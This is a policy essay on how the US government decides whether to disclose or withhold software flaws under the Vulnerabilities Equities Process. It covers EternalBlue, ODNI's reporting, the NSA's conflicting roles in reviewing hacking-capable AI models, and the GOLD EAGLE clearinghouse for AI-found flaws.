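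Congress has since required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to give the intelligence committees classified figures each year on how many flaws agencies submitted, excluded and disclosed. ODNI must also publish how many flaws the government disclosed and how many of those flaws vendors patched. The requirement goes back to 2018, but only one such count seems to be public, in ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, published it as the Biden administration was ending.

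According to this one-page document, the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions, and the board had earlier decided to withhold the other ten. ODNI did not report how many flaws the board withheld that year, so readers can't calculate a disclosure rate. It also did not report how many of the 39 flaws vendors had patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. This gap is strange because the purpose of disclosure is to get flaws repaired, and the 2010 policy had told agencies to report repairs to the secretariat.

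The two official figures are also hard to reconcile. If the 29 new disclosures were 91% of the new cases, the board withheld only about three. At that rate, it would need more than three years to accumulate the ten older flaws it released in 2023. The government may have been withholding a larger share than the NSA's figure suggests, or it may have been releasing flaws from an older reserve. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, estimated that the NSA held dozens of exploitable flaws, not thousands, according to Fortune (2016). His number is an informed guess based on interviews, public documents and budget information.

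### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA hacking tool that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. The *Washington Post* reported in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. In May the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread across Europe and disrupted British hospitals. NotPetya followed in June, and The Century Foundation, a think tank, describes it as even more prolific.

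Both attacks came after the patch, and EternalBlue worked only on computers without it. Earlier disclosure would have given owners years instead of weeks to install it, though some would still not have done so in time.

It is not publicly known whether the board ever reviewed this flaw. If the *Post*'s account is right, the NSA had it by about 2012, when the other agencies were not yet taking part. None of the questions that Daniel published in 2014 covers the risk that someone would steal the tool from the government. One question in the 2017 charter is how likely attackers are to discover a flaw or otherwise learn of it, which is broad enough to include theft.

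The NSA did eventually tell the vendor about the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, so by the agency's way of counting, the case could even be a success. A high disclosure rate therefore does not rule out a disaster.

### Too little disclosure or too much

In 2013 an expert group appointed by President Obama recommended disclosure "in almost all instances for widely used code". The later charter leaves more room for exceptions. An aide to Senator Wyden told Zero Day that the public still doesn't know how often agencies that hack outvote those that defend against hacking, or how many decisions follow an appeal. Moussouris drew attention to the ten flaws that the board had reconsidered. Each time it decided to keep withholding one, the board must have concluded that the risk had not risen enough to justify disclosure.

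Others think the process asks intelligence agencies to give up too much. Daniel himself warned that disclosing a flaw can mean losing intelligence that would have stopped a terrorist attack or exposed other hackers. Dave Aitel, a former NSA scientist, and Matt Tait, who had worked for its British counterpart, called the VEP broken in a 2016 Lawfare essay. They argued that spies need a steady supply of flaws and that disclosing one can help a foreign government discover where spies have used it. They also suspected that the process mainly gave the government public-relations cover, which amounts to the legitimacy effect.

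Much of this dispute depends on how often two parties find the same flaw. If foreign hackers seldom find the flaws the NSA holds, disclosure gives up intelligence and protects few people. In 2017 the research organization RAND studied a private collection of zero-days and estimated that outsiders found about 6% of them in a year. The flaws typically survived for about seven years. If the yearly rate stayed constant, outsiders would find about a third of a collection in seven years. Both sides can cite that figure, since outsiders would find a large minority of the flaws but miss most of them.

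AI models should increase the rate at which different people find the same flaw, because many people can now use the same model to search the same code. A higher rate makes withholding a flaw more dangerous and less useful. The models should also make a disclosed flaw easier to replace, which weakens the intelligence agencies' case for keeping it secret.

### Rules for officials

| | VEP | Review of AI models |
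|---|---|---|
| Rules | Public charter since 2017 | Public order, but an unpublished framework |
| Who decides | A board of ten named departments and offices | The NSA's director decides which models are covered; the developer decides on release, under pressure from several offices |
| Criteria | Published questions without weights | A classified threshold |
| Disagreements | A vote, then an appeal | No known procedure |
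| Reconsideration | Every year | None known |
| Reports to Congress | Yearly by law, partly public | None required |
| Enforcement by outsiders | None | None |

The VEP is better documented in nearly every respect, but only its reporting duty is law. A president can rewrite the rest, as long as the administration notifies the intelligence committees. Healey told Zero Day that the second Trump administration, which has promised more offensive hacking, could easily change the default from disclosing flaws to keeping them secret. A software company can't sue over a decision not to disclose a flaw in its product, and it normally wouldn't know that the government knew about it.

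Agencies have not reliably carried out even their written duties. They ignored the 2010 policy for about three years while it was secret, and ODNI has apparently published only one of the yearly counts that Congress required. If the AI review had a charter like the VEP's, outsiders would at least know what officials were supposed to do, but they would still need regular figures to check whether officials were doing it.

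Unlike the AI review, the VEP governs what the government does with its own information, so a president can impose it without any company's consent. The AI review concerns a company's product, and officials have been reluctant to call it mandatory. But a charter for the AI review could bind officials without giving them any new power over developers. For example, it could require a recorded vote before officials ask a company to delay a model, or set a deadline for them to tell the developer about a jailbreak.

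### When the tester also wants to hack

The NSA defends American systems and breaks into foreign ones. It also runs the VEP's secretariat, which the 2010 policy required to stay "neutral and independent" of the agency's interests. The NSA's director decides which models the AI review covers. The agency has used Mythos since April 2026, and one of its top officials has said the agency wants access to all AI models.

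An agency that tests a model for hacking ability may want that ability for itself, which could distort its advice about a release. Suppose a new model would help thousands of companies find and repair flaws, including several the NSA is exploiting. The NSA would have a reason to recommend limiting early access to a small group, and it could truthfully cite the danger of misuse. Similarly, if its testers found a jailbreak in a model that foreign officials use, they might prefer to keep it secret. No public rule requires American testers to tell a developer about every jailbreak they find.

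There is no public evidence that the NSA has done either. CAISI, which has no hacking mission, told OpenAI immediately about the flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent in 2025. But the protections listed in the June order do not bar the NSA from using a model under review in its own operations.

Taking the NSA out of the testing would lose the judgment of people who break into networks for a living and can tell whether a model is able to do the same. These people don't always favor secrecy. Healey and Daniel (2026) recall in *After the Flood* that the NSA's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the vendor. The VEP keeps this expertise and limits the conflict by giving defensive and civilian departments a vote. The June order gives other departments no vote on which AI models are covered.

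### Whether flaws found by AI go through the VEP

Whether the government has a say in disclosure depends on who runs the model. When a company uses its own model to find a flaw and reports it directly to the vendor, the government has nothing to decide. Most known AI discoveries seem to be of this kind. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that by November 2 Anthropic had marked 5,087 flaws as disclosed and 217 as fixed. That is about 130 times as many disclosures as the VEP produced in fiscal 2023, although many of Anthropic's may be flaws of no use for spying. Anthropic also publishes the number of flaws fixed, which ODNI does not collect for the VEP.

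The charter should apply to flaws an agency finds by running the model, as it would to any other flaw the government discovers. If the NSA uses Mythos to find an unknown flaw, it should submit the flaw for review. Officials do not appear to have confirmed that this happens. According to the news digest *IC Technology & Surveillance* (2026), former NSA official Morgan Adamski warned in April of a coming "equity conversation" about whether to disclose such flaws or keep them for offensive use.

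Flaws that a company or researcher sends to GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse created under the June order, are a harder case. CISA describes the clearinghouse as a way to sort reports for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder and the vendor agree on when to publish. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), qualifying reports become cases in VINCE, an existing disclosure system. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center runs VINCE and has coordinated such disclosures since 1988.

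These reports probably bypass the VEP. The 2017 charter exempts flaws that security researchers find and intend to disclose quickly. CISA also set a precedent in an earlier directive on reports of flaws in federal agencies' own systems, where it said it would not send the bugs it collected to the VEP, according to ITPro's *CISA launches security bug reporting program*. But officials do not seem to have made the same promise for GOLD EAGLE. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) found in August that the government had revealed very little about how GOLD EAGLE would work.

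Because reported flaws skip the VEP, no board can vote to withhold them, but an intelligence agency that can see a report could still exploit the flaw before it is patched. The NSA's director was among the officials consulted when the Treasury set up the clearinghouse, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026). As of July 29, K&L Gates had found no guidance on confidentiality or on who else would receive the flaws that companies submit. A company deciding whether to take part therefore can't tell whether its reports will go only to people who will help fix its software.

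Delay makes this more serious. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center lacks the analysts for a program of this size, and that reports could wait weeks or months without more money. During that time the government would know about an unrepaired flaw without anyone having decided to withhold it. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she also warns that hackers will prefer "one bug jackpot" to attacking a thousand organizations separately. A breach of the clearinghouse could expose unpatched flaws from many companies at once, whereas the thieves who took EternalBlue got one agency's tools.

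The VEP may be unable to handle the number of flaws that agencies can now find for themselves. Its board votes on individual cases after experts have discussed them, which led to 39 disclosures in fiscal 2023. An agency with a model like Mythos might find that many flaws quickly. Healey and Daniel, who ran the process under Obama, now argue that AI is discovering so many flaws that the government must change how it decides which ones to keep secret.
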